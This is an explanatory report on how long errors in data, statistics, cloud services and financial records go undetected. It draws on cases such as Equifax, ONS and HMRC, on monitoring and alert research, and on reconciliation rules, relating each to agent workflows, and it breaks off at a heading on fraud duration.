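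The Equifax error came from a coding issue on an old server that the company was about to replace. Equifax (2022) says the error lasted from 17 March until the company fixed it on 6 April. Inman's *Equifax coding issue possibly skews thousands of mortgage credit scores* (2022) gives the start date as 16 March and cites an anonymous industry source who said about 12% of scores were affected. According to the company's analysis in *Credit Score Coding Issue Fixed*, scores changed by 25 points or more for fewer than 300,000 consumers.

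A person with a wrong score might have paid a higher interest rate or been refused the loan. Neither outcome looks like a data error to an applicant who does not know what the right score would have been. Equifax advised consumers to check their credit reports regularly, but that would not have helped in this case, because the reports were correct and only the scores were wrong. Equifax itself could have detected the error by recalculating a sample of scores from those reports with a version of the program from before the change and comparing the results.

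Equifax fixed the error on 6 April. It began telling lenders in May, according to Newser's *Credit Scores for Millions Were Wrong* (2022), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. A trade publication broke the story that month, according to Money's *Credit Score Snafu*, and Equifax confirmed it publicly on 2 August, 118 days after the fix.

Equifax could correct the program, but only a lender could reconsider a refused loan, and only an applicant who knew of the error had a reason to ask. The latency was at most 20 days for the program, but 138 days for someone who applied on the first day and learned of the error from the August statement. The same gap could occur in an agent workflow when a company repairs a faulty step but does not find out which of that step's past outputs other steps have already used.

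### A wrong figure with a good explanation

On 21 May 2025 the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) announced that consumer prices had risen by 3.5% in the year to April. It had calculated the effect of vehicle tax (Vehicle Excise Duty) from an extract of Department for Transport licensing data that overstated the number of vehicles paying the rates for the first year of registration. ONS (2025) put the true inflation rate at 3.4% in a correction on 5 June. The difference before rounding was 0.126 percentage points.

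A rise in this component was to be expected that month, because in April electric cars had become subject to the tax and some of the rates for new petrol and diesel cars had doubled. The ONS bulletin accordingly listed the tax among the main reasons services inflation had gone up. The invoice company's monthly report had similarly given a reason for the rise in repair costs. But the bulletin's explanation was partly true, which makes such an error harder to catch. A check for unusual movements would have flagged the tax, but a reviewer would have had a good reason to dismiss the flag.

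Some outsiders were suspicious all the same. Robert Wood, chief economist at the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics, said an error had been obvious as soon as the figures came out, according to The Spectator's *The ONS blunders. Again* (2025). Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025) hardly changed its forecasts after the correction, because it "had assumed a good chance that VED was wrong". Both statements were made after the error was known, so hindsight may have made the suspicion look firmer than it was. If the suspicion was real, evidence of the error appeared and was first recognised very quickly, but the people who recognised it could not correct the data.

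The date when the ONS or the transport department discovered the error is less certain. Rourke (2025), then acting National Statistician, told a parliamentary committee that the discovery followed publication, which puts it between 21 May and 5 June. According to The Spectator, the true figure emerged only after the department had corrected its own mistake. The department's published vehicle statistics did not contain the error, so comparing the extract with them might have revealed it before publication, if both covered the same vehicles and period.

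After the error was found, the ONS left the published April rate at 3.5%, as its revisions policy required, and used correct data from May onwards.

Later that year HMRC found two errors in data it supplies for other statistics. It had left some payment streams out of its figures for value added tax, so the ONS overstated government borrowing. *An update and explanation on the public sector finance statistics* (Benford, 2025) put the effect at about £1 billion for the financial year to March 2025 and £200 million to £500 million a month after that. HMRC reported the error itself, and the ONS published its correction on 8 October, so the error lasted at least six months. Benford, a director-general at the ONS, wrote that the office has difficulty checking such inputs independently. An organisation in this position has to wait for its supplier to notice an error.

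The second error lasted longer, about 20 months. In November 2025, HMRC (2025) announced that its figures for exports of mineral fuels had been too low since March 2024. HMRC's *UK regional trade in goods statistics, fourth quarter, October to December 2025* (2026) gives the correction for 2024 as £5.1 billion, or 1.4% of that year's exports. Humpherson, the head of the UK's statistics regulator, notes in the letter *Review of HMRC statistics* that the error also affected the trade statistics of the ONS and, through them, its estimates of gross domestic product.

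### Complaints as a signal

About 6.9 million families in the UK receive Child Benefit. Some keep receiving it after they have moved abroad, and in 2024 HMRC began to look for them in flight data from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. These data are known to include passengers who booked a flight but stayed at home, and to miss the return of people who flew out and came back by ferry, by train or across the Irish land border. In a pilot, experienced staff therefore first checked payroll tax records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK. This check removed 12% of the matches, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

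For the full rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, who lacked the experience to judge payroll records. At a workshop in May 2025, employees moved the payroll check to the end of the process. From August, HMRC suspended each family's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry into them, and asked for proof of residence. It did this to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of them as eligible and 38% as ineligible. In the meantime it had made proof easier by accepting confirmation by telephone, so the 59% may include some ineligible people.

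One of the families had booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023 and cancelled it because of a serious illness. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that the mother, Sharna Vincent, received HMRC's letter on 15 October 2025. The misleading record had done no harm for two years. It would have been too old to matter in the pilot, which covered absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout covered five years. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout began. HMRC was monitoring the share of claimants who matched the flight data, which was about the same as in the pilot and so did not reveal the change.

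HMRC employees, following guidance, suspended payments by hand rather than by automated decision. Their involvement did not prevent the errors. This is less surprising given that the process no longer included payroll records, the one widely available source that could have contradicted the flight data.

HMRC's indicators were the number of compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses prevented. None measured harm to eligible families, and some could improve because of it. If a claimant did not answer within a month, HMRC ended the payments. An eligible parent who had missed the letter, or had given up on its 14 pages and more than 70 questions, would presumably have counted as a success unless she later appealed.

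HMRC could also see complaints about Child Benefit as a whole, and these did not rise. With about one family in 290 under enquiry, even many complaints from this group would have made little difference to the total. The number of calls about the enquiries was more informative, but HMRC expected it to go up as it opened more of them. The useful measure was the number of calls in relation to the number of active enquiries, which the National Audit Office later calculated week by week:

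| Week beginning | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls handled | Calls per 100 active enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 10 |
| 1 September | 229 | 1,534 | 74 | 5 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 8 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 13 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 13 |
| 27 October | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16 |

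From mid-August to late September the rate moved between 4 and 10. In the week of 29 September it jumped to 13. At the previous week's rate HMRC would have received about 670 calls, but it handled 1,131. Some people call more than once, so the calls are not independent, but the difference is too large to be chance. HMRC became aware of the need to act in mid-October, about two weeks after the rate jumped. A government minister gave Parliament the same date (Tomlinson, 2026, *Child Benefit*).

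HMRC then took another two weeks to stop opening enquiries, which it did only at the end of October. It opened more in the week of 20 October than in any other week, and more than 14,000 after the first week of the month. If the overall share of eligible claimants applies to those 14,000, stopping after that first week would have spared roughly 8,000 eligible families an enquiry.

It is harder to tell whether HMRC could have recognised the problem in August. Ten calls per 100 enquiries may be normal when a family's payments stop, and the number of calls does not show which callers are eligible. But if dozens of callers say that they never left the country, someone can look up a few of them in the payroll records. HMRC made this check for everyone at the end of October, in a simplified form that it taught to the temporary staff. By mid-November, the check had led HMRC to reinstate 5,327 payments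 automatically. Checking a small sample in August might have shown the problem when fewer than 2,000 families were affected.

For an agent workflow, this suggests counting complaints relative to the cases the agent has handled and checking a few of them against an independent source. Complaints still come only after the harm. They also come from people with the time and confidence to complain, so their pattern may be a poor guide to where the errors are.

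### Size, speed and the voices of those affected

The cases do not show that errors involving larger sums come to light faster. Citigroup's $81 trillion error lasted for a night and 90 minutes, but £5.1 billion in missing exports went unnoticed for 20 months, much longer than the suspension of Child Benefit payments worth less than £30 a week for a first child. The delays fit better with an error's size relative to what is normal in the record that someone watches. Knight had billions of dollars in an account with a limit of $2 million. The missing exports were little more than 1% of the total. The Child Benefit error could not be seen in total complaints but was clear in the calls per enquiry. This agrees with the models, in which the delay depends on the size of a shift compared with ordinary variation. Yet two people at Citigroup had the most extreme figure of all in front of them and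 approved it, so size helps only if someone compares the figure with an expectation.

The speed of the harm explains less of the difference in latency. Families lost their Child Benefit as soon as HMRC opened an enquiry, yet this error had the longest latency of the six. Knight also suffered immediate harm but noticed it within minutes of the market opening, probably because it was losing its own money. The two errors that organisations caught within a day both appeared in their own accounts, while the other four mainly affected outsiders and lasted for days or weeks. But those two organisations were also the only financial firms, where staff watch positions and balances throughout the day. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of bearing the loss from the effect of constant monitoring.

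Child Benefit claimants called and still waited ten weeks, but without their calls and the press reports that followed, the suspensions could have gone on for much longer. HMRC had dropped its main independent check, and its other indicators showed nothing unusual. The case is therefore misleading to compare with the COVID-19 and credit score errors, which lasted up to 7 and 20 days even though the people who missed a warning or had a wrong score could not have known of the error. The export error may be a better guide to what happens when nobody outside has a reason to complain.

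In all six cases, a record that contradicted the error probably existed when the error began or soon after, and most of the latency was spent waiting for someone to compare the records or take the result seriously. The failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues analysed suggest the same pattern. Selection may explain part of the pattern in the case reports, however, since an error that no record contradicts is unlikely to be discovered.

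## Surveys and operating records of data and cloud teams

Surveys of the people who maintain data and incident records from their systems can show how long ordinary errors last. Most of the available figures come from cloud services and data pipelines (series of programs that copy, clean and combine data on a schedule). They hardly cover agents, although some recent cloud studies concern services that run language models.

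### What data teams remember

Monte Carlo, which sells data-monitoring software, commissioned three surveys from the polling firm Wakefield Research. It published results from the first in *Data Engineers Spend Two Days Per Week Firefighting Bad Data* (2022), from the second in Monte Carlo (2023), and from the third, a 2024 survey, in *Wakefield Survey*.

| Survey | Respondents | Share who take four hours or more to detect an incident |
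|---|---|---|
| April–May 2022 | 300 data professionals | 75% (the 2023 release gives 62%) |
| March 2023 | 200 data professionals | 68% |
| April–May 2024 | 200 data engineers in the US | 70% ("longer than 4 hours") |

In 2024, respondents were asked, "How long does it typically take to detect a data incident?" The longest range in the published results is three days to a week, so the results can't show an error that lasted 20 months, like the missing UK exports. Respondents answered from memory, and only about incidents that someone had found. Monte Carlo also has an interest in the answer, because its product is meant to speed up detection.

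The two figures for 2022, 62% and 75%, may differ because they cover different ranges of answers. According to VentureBeat, 62% of the 2022 respondents said that detection took five to eight hours. If that is correct, the 2023 release compared everyone who answered four hours or more in 2023 with only the five-to-eight-hour group from 2022. The share answering four hours or more would have fallen from 75% to 68%, not risen from 62% as the release announced. With samples this small, even that fall could be chance, so the surveys give no good evidence of a trend.

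In 2023, 74% of respondents said that business users identify problems first "all or most of the time". The 2023 release gives 47% for the previous year. But in the 2022 release, nearly half said that problems the data team had missed affected business users most or all of the time, which is a different finding. The question may have changed between the surveys, which would explain at least part of the increase. The 74% still suggests that many teams first learn of an error from a complaint, as HMRC did.

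Another often-repeated figure is 15 hours per incident. The 2023 release gives this as the average time to resolve an incident, but Monte Carlo's *The State of Data Quality for 2026* attributes it to the 2023 survey as the time to detect, investigate and resolve one. Under the first definition, the figure may not include any detection time, so it can't be used to measure detection latency.

The incident counts are no more reliable. Respondents in 2023 reported an average of 67 incidents a month and had an average of 642 tables. Monte Carlo's own records show about one incident a year for every ten tables, so a company of that size would have about 64 a year, roughly a twelfth of what respondents reported. APMdigest's *Data Issues Take 2 Days to Identify and Fix* reports that a survey by Bigeye, a rival vendor, found a median of five to ten incidents in three months. People probably counted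 different things as incidents. The surveys make it plausible that detection often takes hours, but they can't support a more exact estimate.

### How automated data checks work

Data teams usually check each batch of data as it arrives. In the invoice workflow, a schema check would confirm that the table has the expected columns and that the amounts are numbers. A volume check would compare the number of invoices with the usual number, and a freshness check would raise an alert if no new ones had arrived since yesterday. A distribution check would measure properties of the whole batch, such as the average value or the share of empty fields.

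Distribution checks can catch errors that leave the form of the data intact. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from Google's search engine, where a program that recorded the age of web pages in days later switched to hours. The recorded age of a 30-day-old page became 720. The column still contained valid numbers, and later programs kept using them without any error message.

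Someone has to set the limits for each check, which is a lot of work for a company with thousands of tables. Auto-Validate-by-History, a method developed largely at Microsoft, learns them from earlier runs of the same pipeline. Suppose a statistic had an average of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σ* in those runs. The method can allow any value within a distance *β* of the average and raise an alarm outside that range. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, then limits the chance of a false alarm:

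chance of a false alarm ≤ (*σ*/*β*)².

In one of the paper's examples, about 90% of the entries in a column are normally filled in, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Limits of 85% and 95% are five standard deviations from the average, so at most 4% of good batches will cause an alarm. Limits of 80% and 100% lower that maximum to 1%, but more entries can then go missing before an alarm goes off. These bounds are cautious, because if the statistic follows a normal distribution, even the narrower limits give a false alarm in fewer than one batch in a million.

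Some statistics have no stable average. If a website's traffic grows every day, a fixed upper limit will eventually trigger an alarm on good data. For such statistics, the method instead checks the change from one day to the next, or from one Monday to the next if the pattern is weekly.

To choose among hundreds of possible checks for each column, it then damages copies of the column in 60 ways, for example by deleting values or multiplying them by ten. It looks for a combination of checks that catches as many of these errors as possible without exceeding a set limit on false alarms. For a table that has always had one row for each of the 50 US states, a good choice is to require exactly 50 different states.

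None of this would have helped much with the misread repair bill, which would disappear in a daily average as it does in a monthly total. Tu and colleagues had the same difficulty in their tests, where occasional wrong or missing digits were the hardest to detect of the errors they planted in numerical columns.

### How well the checks perform

A check's precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall is the share of bad batches that it catches. Tu and colleagues measured both on 2,000 columns from Microsoft's production pipelines, each followed through 60 runs. For precision, they gave each method 30 past batches and tested whether it flagged the next real one as faulty. They counted every alarm as false because a manual review of 100 columns had found no errors. For recall, they replaced the next batch with a similar column from elsewhere in Microsoft's data, and in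 a separate test they planted ten common kinds of error.

Auto-Validate-by-History outperformed more than 20 other methods in the paper's plots of precision against recall. With recommended settings, Google's TensorFlow Data Validation and Amazon's Deequ rarely raised false alarms (high precision) but missed many of the bad batches (low recall). The paper attributes this to fixed settings that do not adapt to each pipeline. Auto-Validate-by-History also detected all three real incidents that Microsoft's engineers pointed out, though three is too few to estimate recall on real errors.

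These results may not carry over to other data. *Automated Data Quality Validation in an End-to-End GNN Framework* (2025) tested several tools on an Airbnb and a bicycle data set with real errors. Every tool caught all the bad batches, so they differed only in false alarms. Two automatic validators flagged every batch, including the clean ones. The Google and Amazon tools, which had missed errors at Microsoft, raised too many false alarms on the Airbnb data with automatically chosen rules but did well on the bicycle data. With rules tuned by an expert, they did well on both.

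More rules can help when the existing ones cover only the form of the data. In *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026), a basic set of hand-written tests caught 7 of 16 planted anomalies. It caught all four errors in the keys that identify and link records, but none of the six in a batch concerning the meaning or permitted range of values. A larger set caught all 16, whether people or a language model wrote the additional rules. The language model took about 11 seconds. The result of 16 out of 16 is probably optimistic, because people who design both the rules and the anomalies may think of the same problems.

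A check can also act without waiting for a person. *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (2026) simulated a pipeline that combines companies' customer records and receives updates every hour. The pipeline learned from the first 24 batches how many contact updates normally lack an e-mail address. In normal batches, the share averaged 0.7% and never exceeded 7.7%. In batch 83 the simulated fault removed every address, and the pipeline held the whole batch before any of it reached the customer records. There were no false alarms in the other 119 batches. A fault that empties an entire column is about the easiest kind to detect, but the example shows how a boundary check can eliminate the wait for recognition, because the program that detects the fault can also act on it.

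### What too many alerts do

Most checks still send their alerts to people, and even a tiny rate of false alarms can overwhelm them. Suppose a company has 1,000 tables with 20 columns each and checks every column once a day. If 0.1% of the checks raise a false alarm, it gets 140 false alerts a week. Going by Monte Carlo's records, the company would have about two incidents a week, and 34% of incidents are expected variation or intended changes that need no correction. Only about one alert in a hundred would then concern a real error.

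If each alert takes 15 minutes to investigate and an employee has one day a week for the job, she can investigate 32 of the week's 142 alerts. An alert about a real error has less than a one-in-four chance of being among them. The other 110 join a backlog that grows every week until she starts closing alerts without reading them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, she would get about 16 alerts a week and could investigate them all in half a day. She would then recognize real errors much sooner, even if the signal arrived no earlier. Stricter alarm limits would delay the signal somewhat, though the models suggest that the added delay is often small.

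Monte Carlo's records from 11 million tables indicate that people respond less as alerts accumulate. The rate of updates and responses drops by 15% once a channel receives more than 50 alerts a week, and by another 20% above 100. If these are successive relative declines, teams in the busiest channels respond about a third less often than those in quiet ones. Volume may not be the only cause, since busy channels may also carry less important alerts. A response is only a click or a status update, which doesn't prove that anyone understood the problem.

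People clicked on alerts in chat channels four times as often as on alerts sent by e-mail. Knight Capital's 97 warnings reached its staff by e-mail. Teams new to monitoring labeled 32% of incidents as critical, compared with 18% for more experienced teams. If a third of all incidents are labeled critical, staff can no longer use the label to decide what to look at first.

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in more detail. Meta installs each new version of a program on a few servers first. Automatic health checks compare these with servers that still run the old version, and most pipelines undo the change if a check fails. The comparison removes many false alarms, because a surge of visitors affects both groups. But some checks had limits so tight that ordinary fluctuations set them off, and others relied on too few servers. Engineers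 stopped investigating when such checks failed and eventually applied to have them deleted. Other checks went out of date because the services they protected changed daily.

Meta began to record whether each alarm had been justified, partly by checking whether engineers retried a change after the system had undone it. Before changing a check, its owner could run the new version on 30 days of past data to see which real problems it would have caught and which false alarms it would have raised. Without this test, owners might have loosened their checks until they caught nothing. Within a year the false positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the official figure was only slightly too low. Improving the default checks did more good overall than helping individual owners, because most owners had never changed the defaults.

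An agent workflow could use this design when its model changes. The invoice company could send a tenth of its invoices to the new model and the rest to the old one for a few days, then compare how often each model's results differed from the purchase orders. The company would not need to know the normal error rate in advance, because it could get that rate from the old model's results.

### How cloud providers learn of incidents

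Large cloud providers record when an incident began, who or what noticed it and how it ended. In *How to Fight Production Incidents* (2022), Ghosh and colleagues examined severe incidents at a Microsoft service with hundreds of millions of users. Satarin (2023), summarizing the paper in slides of the same title, identifies the service as Microsoft Teams and gives the number of incidents as 152. Incidents caused by code bugs or by failures in services that Teams depended on took longest to detect. The sample included only severe incidents with a complete written review, so minor errors that lingered for months would be missing.

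A later Microsoft study, *Intelligent monitoring*, examined a year of incidents and identified six main reasons why monitors miss them. In some cases the service did not produce the necessary signal, or no monitor used it. In others the monitor covered the wrong part of the system, had unsuitable alert rules or contained bugs. The sixth reason was poor documentation. More frequent checks would not fix any of these problems.

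Even when alerts exist, someone has to conclude that together they amount to an incident. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting the Fog of War*, found that a long tail of cloud incidents at Microsoft took a long time to declare. They developed a program that looks for combinations of alerts likely to indicate a real incident, so that engineers do not have to connect the alerts themselves.

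Microsoft's services that run generative AI models have depended more on people to notice problems than its other cloud services have. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared records of both from June 2020 to February 2024 in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
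| False alarms among incidents reported by monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among incidents reported by people | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents reported by monitors | 25.9 | 74.4 |

The AI services thus had both more misses and more false alarms, so changing the alert thresholds alone could not have fixed their monitoring. One reason was that many of the services were new, with 45.9% still in development or preview. Another was that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of services. One such monitor raised an alert when more than 4% of calls had failed within an hour, so it would not have detected a model that answered every call with nonsense. In 14.5% of the severe AI incidents, the main symptom was that the service ran without errors but returned a bad answer or filtered content wrongly. Users often reported these cases.

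In a more recent study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) found a larger role for automatic detection. They analyzed 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 at a Microsoft service that runs AI models, and automatic systems detected 74% of them before a customer complained. But the researchers assigned every incident an error code, such as a timeout or a server failure, so the 74% covers only failures with an explicit symptom. An agent that misreads an invoice produces no such symptom. Even some of the failures in the study took longer to detect because the affected service had few users or its alarm thresholds were too loose. With few users, evidence accumulates slowly, as the models in the earlier section predict.

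In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The estimated median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure failures and 720 hours for failures of the measurements that should have revealed a problem. Measurement failures plausibly take longer to detect, but the numbers are weak evidence. A single author collected the cases from public sources, and 720 hours is exactly 30 days, which looks like a rounded guess. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which was not an AI system.

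### Processors that calculate wrongly

Some defective computer processors also return wrong answers to certain calculations without any error message, but otherwise work normally. Engineers call this silent data corruption. The next program uses the wrong result, much as step 2 of the invoice workflow uses the amount from step 1.

Meta runs calculations with known answers to find such processors. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) calls these tests opportunistic if they run while a machine is already out of service, for instance during maintenance. Opportunistic tests take up little working time, but a machine that rarely needs maintenance is rarely tested. Periodic tests cover every machine by taking each one out of production on a fixed schedule, such as every 15 days, but this uses up working time.

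A third option is to test machines in production during idle moments. These online tests must be light enough not to disturb users, so each run may catch fewer defects, but running them more often can make up for this. By the formula for periodic checks, a thorough test every 15 days that finds 90% of defects has a mean delay of 9.2 days. A light daily test that finds 10% has a mean delay of 9.5 days, provided that each run's chance of finding a defect is independent of earlier runs.

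That condition is hard to meet, because a defect may appear only with particular numbers. Meta's opportunistic tests therefore use random inputs. The invoice company's test invoices should also vary, because a fixed set would never reveal problems with a typeface it does not contain.

Testing finds only some of the defective machines. In an example from *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), a few days of tests after installation, before the machines entered use, found 12% of the defective ones. Online and offline tests during operation found another 29%. The remaining 59% were presumably found in other ways, such as through errors in users' work.

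## Financial reconciliation and the detection of fraud

In most of the case reports, two records disagreed and nobody had compared them in time. Accountants routinely compare two separately kept records of the same thing, such as a company's ledger and its bank statement, and look for an explanation of every difference. They call this reconciliation, and it is probably the check from older systems that applies most directly to agents that handle invoices and payments.

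### Matching a ledger to a bank statement

The invoice company's ledger includes a cash account, which lists the payments and receipts the company believes have gone through its bank account. The bank keeps its own list, and a program compares the two at the end of March.

| Entry | Ledger | Bank statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | $50,000 | $50,000 | Match |
| Customer payment, 4 March | +$12,000 | +$12,000 | Match |
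| Stationery, 9 March | −$480 | −$840 | Break: wrong amount |
| Rent, 12 March | −$3,200 | −$3,200 | Match |
| Rent, entered again on 13 March | −$3,200 | None | Break: duplicate |
| Repair firm, 20 March | −$7,300 | −$7,300 | Match |
| Insurance, 24 March | −$1,500 | −$1,500 | Match |
| Bank fee, 31 March | None | −$35 | Break: missing entry |
| Customer payment, 31 March | +$2,600 | None until 1 April | Break: timing |
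| Closing balance | $48,920 | $49,125 | Difference of $205 |

The program first pairs entries that have the same reference number and amount and whose dates are at most three days apart. It then tries looser rules on the remaining entries, such as pairing one bank deposit with several customer invoices that add up to it. Companies often set a tolerance so that a few cents of rounding on a foreign payment do not prevent a match. A break is a difference that remains after these steps and that nobody has explained yet.

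Here the program finds four breaks, and a clerk goes through them. The stationery bill shows $840, so the ledger entry has two digits swapped. The second rent entry has no matching payment. The bank fee is genuine but has to be added to the ledger. The customer's $2,600 reaches the bank on 1 April, so that break disappears without a correction. After corrections for the other three, the ledger shows $51,725, which equals the bank's $49,125 plus the $2,600 in transit.

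The four breaks add up to $6,195, but the closing balances differed by only $205 because some breaks made the ledger too high and one made it too low. Comparing balances is quick and is enough to expose an extreme error like Citigroup's $81 trillion credit. But smaller errors can cancel out, so a reconciliation has to match individual entries.

A tolerance can hide errors too. If the program accepts differences of up to $1, and the bank takes 40 cents more than the ledger shows on each of 10,000 payments, the company is $4,000 short and the program flags none of the payments. The company can guard against this by also limiting the sum of the differences it accepts.

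### Following up the breaks

A break ends the wait for a signal. The wait for recognition then depends on what people do with the list of breaks.

Accountants sort the list by age, because most timing differences clear within a few days and most errors do not. A customer's payment that has been in transit for two days is normal, but one still in transit after two weeks has probably gone to the wrong account or never existed. Age is therefore often a better guide than size to which breaks need attention.

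Many companies add escalation rules. A break might go to a supervisor after five days and to the finance director after 30, or to both at once if it exceeds $10,000. Such rules make a clerk less likely to dismiss a real error as a price change, provided that each break stays open until someone documents the reason for it and that a second person reviews the reasons for large breaks.

Timing differences make frequent reconciliation more work. If a company makes 100 payments a day and each takes two working days to appear on the bank statement, a monthly reconciliation turns up about 200 harmless breaks a month, while a daily one turns up about 200 a day. The company can hide breaks until they are three days old, which removes nearly all of these false alarms but delays alerts about real errors by three days.

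If $900 arrives without a reference, the clerk can't tell which customer paid it. She can record it in a suspense account, a temporary account for money whose purpose is unknown. The ledger and the bank statement then agree again and the break leaves the list, but one customer still appears to owe $900. If nobody reviews the suspense account, the error can stay there for years, so items in suspense need to be sorted by age and escalated just as breaks are. An agent that closes a company's books could also empty the list of breaks this way, which is a reason to have someone else approve entries to the suspense account.

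### Errors that match

Two of the matched lines in the table are wrong, including the repair bill. Step 1 misread $1,300 as $7,300, and in this version of the example the company pays suppliers automatically from the ledger. The bank received an order for $7,300, paid it and reported it correctly. The ledger and the bank's record therefore agree to the cent, even though the company has lost $6,000 for now.

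The bank statement is not an independent check on the amount of this payment, even though an outside organization keeps it, because the payment order came from the ledger. If an employee had paid the repair firm from the paper invoice, the statement would have shown $1,300 and the reconciliation would have produced a break of $6,000. Whether a statement provides an independent check depends on where each figure came from, which may differ between two payments on the same page.

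The duplicate rent entry was found for a similar reason. The mistake was only in the ledger, which showed two payments while the bank statement showed one. If step 1 had read the same invoice twice and the company had paid both entries, the bank statement would have matched the ledger. Bank reconciliation thus finds errors that arise after the payment order or separately from it, but misses errors that were already in the order. An agent at the start of a workflow makes its errors before the order, so automating payments can reduce the protection that the bank statement used to provide.

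The other wrong line is the insurance payment, which step 2 assigned to office supplies. Its amount, date and recipient are correct. A bank statement does not show how a company classifies its costs, so it can't reveal this error or a cost assigned to the wrong project. An invoice that got lost before anyone entered or paid it is missing from both records, so it doesn't produce a break either.

Other comparisons can find some of these errors. Before paying, many companies match each invoice with the purchase order and a record that the goods or services arrived. If the order for the repair gave a price of $1,300, this three-way match would have stopped the payment. The insurance error is harder to catch because no outsider keeps a record of the company's categories. Catching it would require a second classification of the original bill, or a manager who knows that she did not order $1,500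 of stationery.

### How often regulators require a comparison

If a firm that holds other people's money goes a long time between reconciliations, it may fail before anyone notices that money is missing. Regulators in the UK and the US have recently shortened the interval.

Since 7 May 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has required payment and e-money firms to carry out two reconciliations every business day. These firms hold customers' money, for instance on prepaid cards or during a transfer abroad, and have to keep it safe in case they fail. The internal reconciliation uses the firm's own records to compare what it owes customers with what it has set aside for them, which can show that it has set aside too little. The external one compares those records with the bank's, which can show that the money in the firm's records is not in the bank.

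The FCA acted because payment firms that became insolvent between 2018 and 2023 were missing 65% of their customers' money on average. Clerical errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large. A daily reconciliation doesn't stop a firm from spending its customers' money, but it does show the gap while it is still small, provided that the firm does the work honestly and someone acts on the result. According to the FCA's *Changes to the safeguarding regime for payments and e-money firms*, the rules also strengthen reporting and should make it easier for the regulator to intervene. Small payment institutions can choose whether to comply. The FCA has planned a second stage, in which its own regime would replace the existing legal requirements.

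US brokers that hold customers' cash must calculate the net amount they owe and keep enough in a reserve account to cover it. Large brokers used to do this weekly. Since 30 June 2026, they have had to do it daily if the amounts counted as owed to customers, before deductions, average at least $500 million. *Daily Customer and Broker-Dealer Proprietary Account (PAB) Reserve Computations*, a notice from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, gives the threshold and dates. The Securities and Exchange Commission first set the deadline for the end of 2025, then postponed it by six months, according to its web page *Daily Computation of Customer and Broker-Dealer Reserve Requirements* (2023, later updated).

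The reserve calculation mainly keeps the reserve in line with balances that change every day, and is only partly a search for mistakes. Still, the earlier formula for periodic checks gives an idea of how much sooner a daily calculation finds a gap than a weekly one. If the checks never miss, a gap that opens at a random moment lasts 3.5 days on average with a weekly check and just under one day with a check every working day, counting weekends. The interval can be longer around holidays because SEC staff do not object if brokers skip certain days. The FINRA notice lists 23 such weekdays for 2027, and at Thanksgiving in 2026, five days could pass between calculations.

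A third measure, also American, is still only a proposal. It followed the 2024 bankruptcy of Synapse Financial Technologies, a company that connected banks with financial apps. The app customers' money often sat in shared accounts at a bank, which depended on other companies' records to know who owned how much. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, reports in its proposal, *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024), that the banks had significant difficulty obtaining and reconciling Synapse's records. For months, customers could not access money that some needed for daily expenses.

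A bank in this position may know exactly how much is in the shared account but not how much belongs to each customer. If a program credits Ann with $100 that Ben paid in, the total stays the same, so comparing totals would not reveal the error, however often the bank did it. The records have to show each customer's share, and someone has to compare these shares with a separate source, such as the customers' own payments.

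The FDIC proposed that banks keep a record of every owner's balance in custodial deposit accounts. If another company kept the records, the bank would need uninterrupted access to them, even if that company went bankrupt, and someone independent of the company would have to validate them. Fenwick's *FDIC Proposes More Oversight on Custodial Deposit Accounts* says the proposal would require daily reconciliation and yearly validation. BCLP's *Synapse Failure Spurs FDIC to Specify Record Keeping for Bank Sponsored Fintechs* cites the agency's estimate that compliance would cost US banks $250 million in the first year and $120 million in each later year.

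The proposal seems to have stalled. The FDIC extended the public comment period to January 2025, according to its *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts; Extension of Comment Period* (2024). The agency's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities*, which lists the main rules it was planning in late 2025, does not include the proposal. There is no sign that the agency has adopted or formally withdrawn the rule. A separate FDIC proposal, from 17 November 2026, concerns the fees that banks pay financial technology companies for bringing in deposits, according to PYMNTS's *FDIC Proposal Details How Banks Can Pay FinTechs in Deposit Deals* (2026).

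It is too early to tell how much time the two adopted rules save. The UK rule has applied for seven months and the US rule for five, and shortfalls that began earlier may still be hidden. Researchers could study the US rule by comparing how long shortfalls last at brokers just above the $500 million threshold, which must now calculate daily, and at those just below it, which need not but are probably similar in other ways. Until someone does this, the expected saving is only a calculation that assumes a daily check is as thorough as a weekly one. A firm that rushes its daily checks could save less time than expected.

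### How long frauds last

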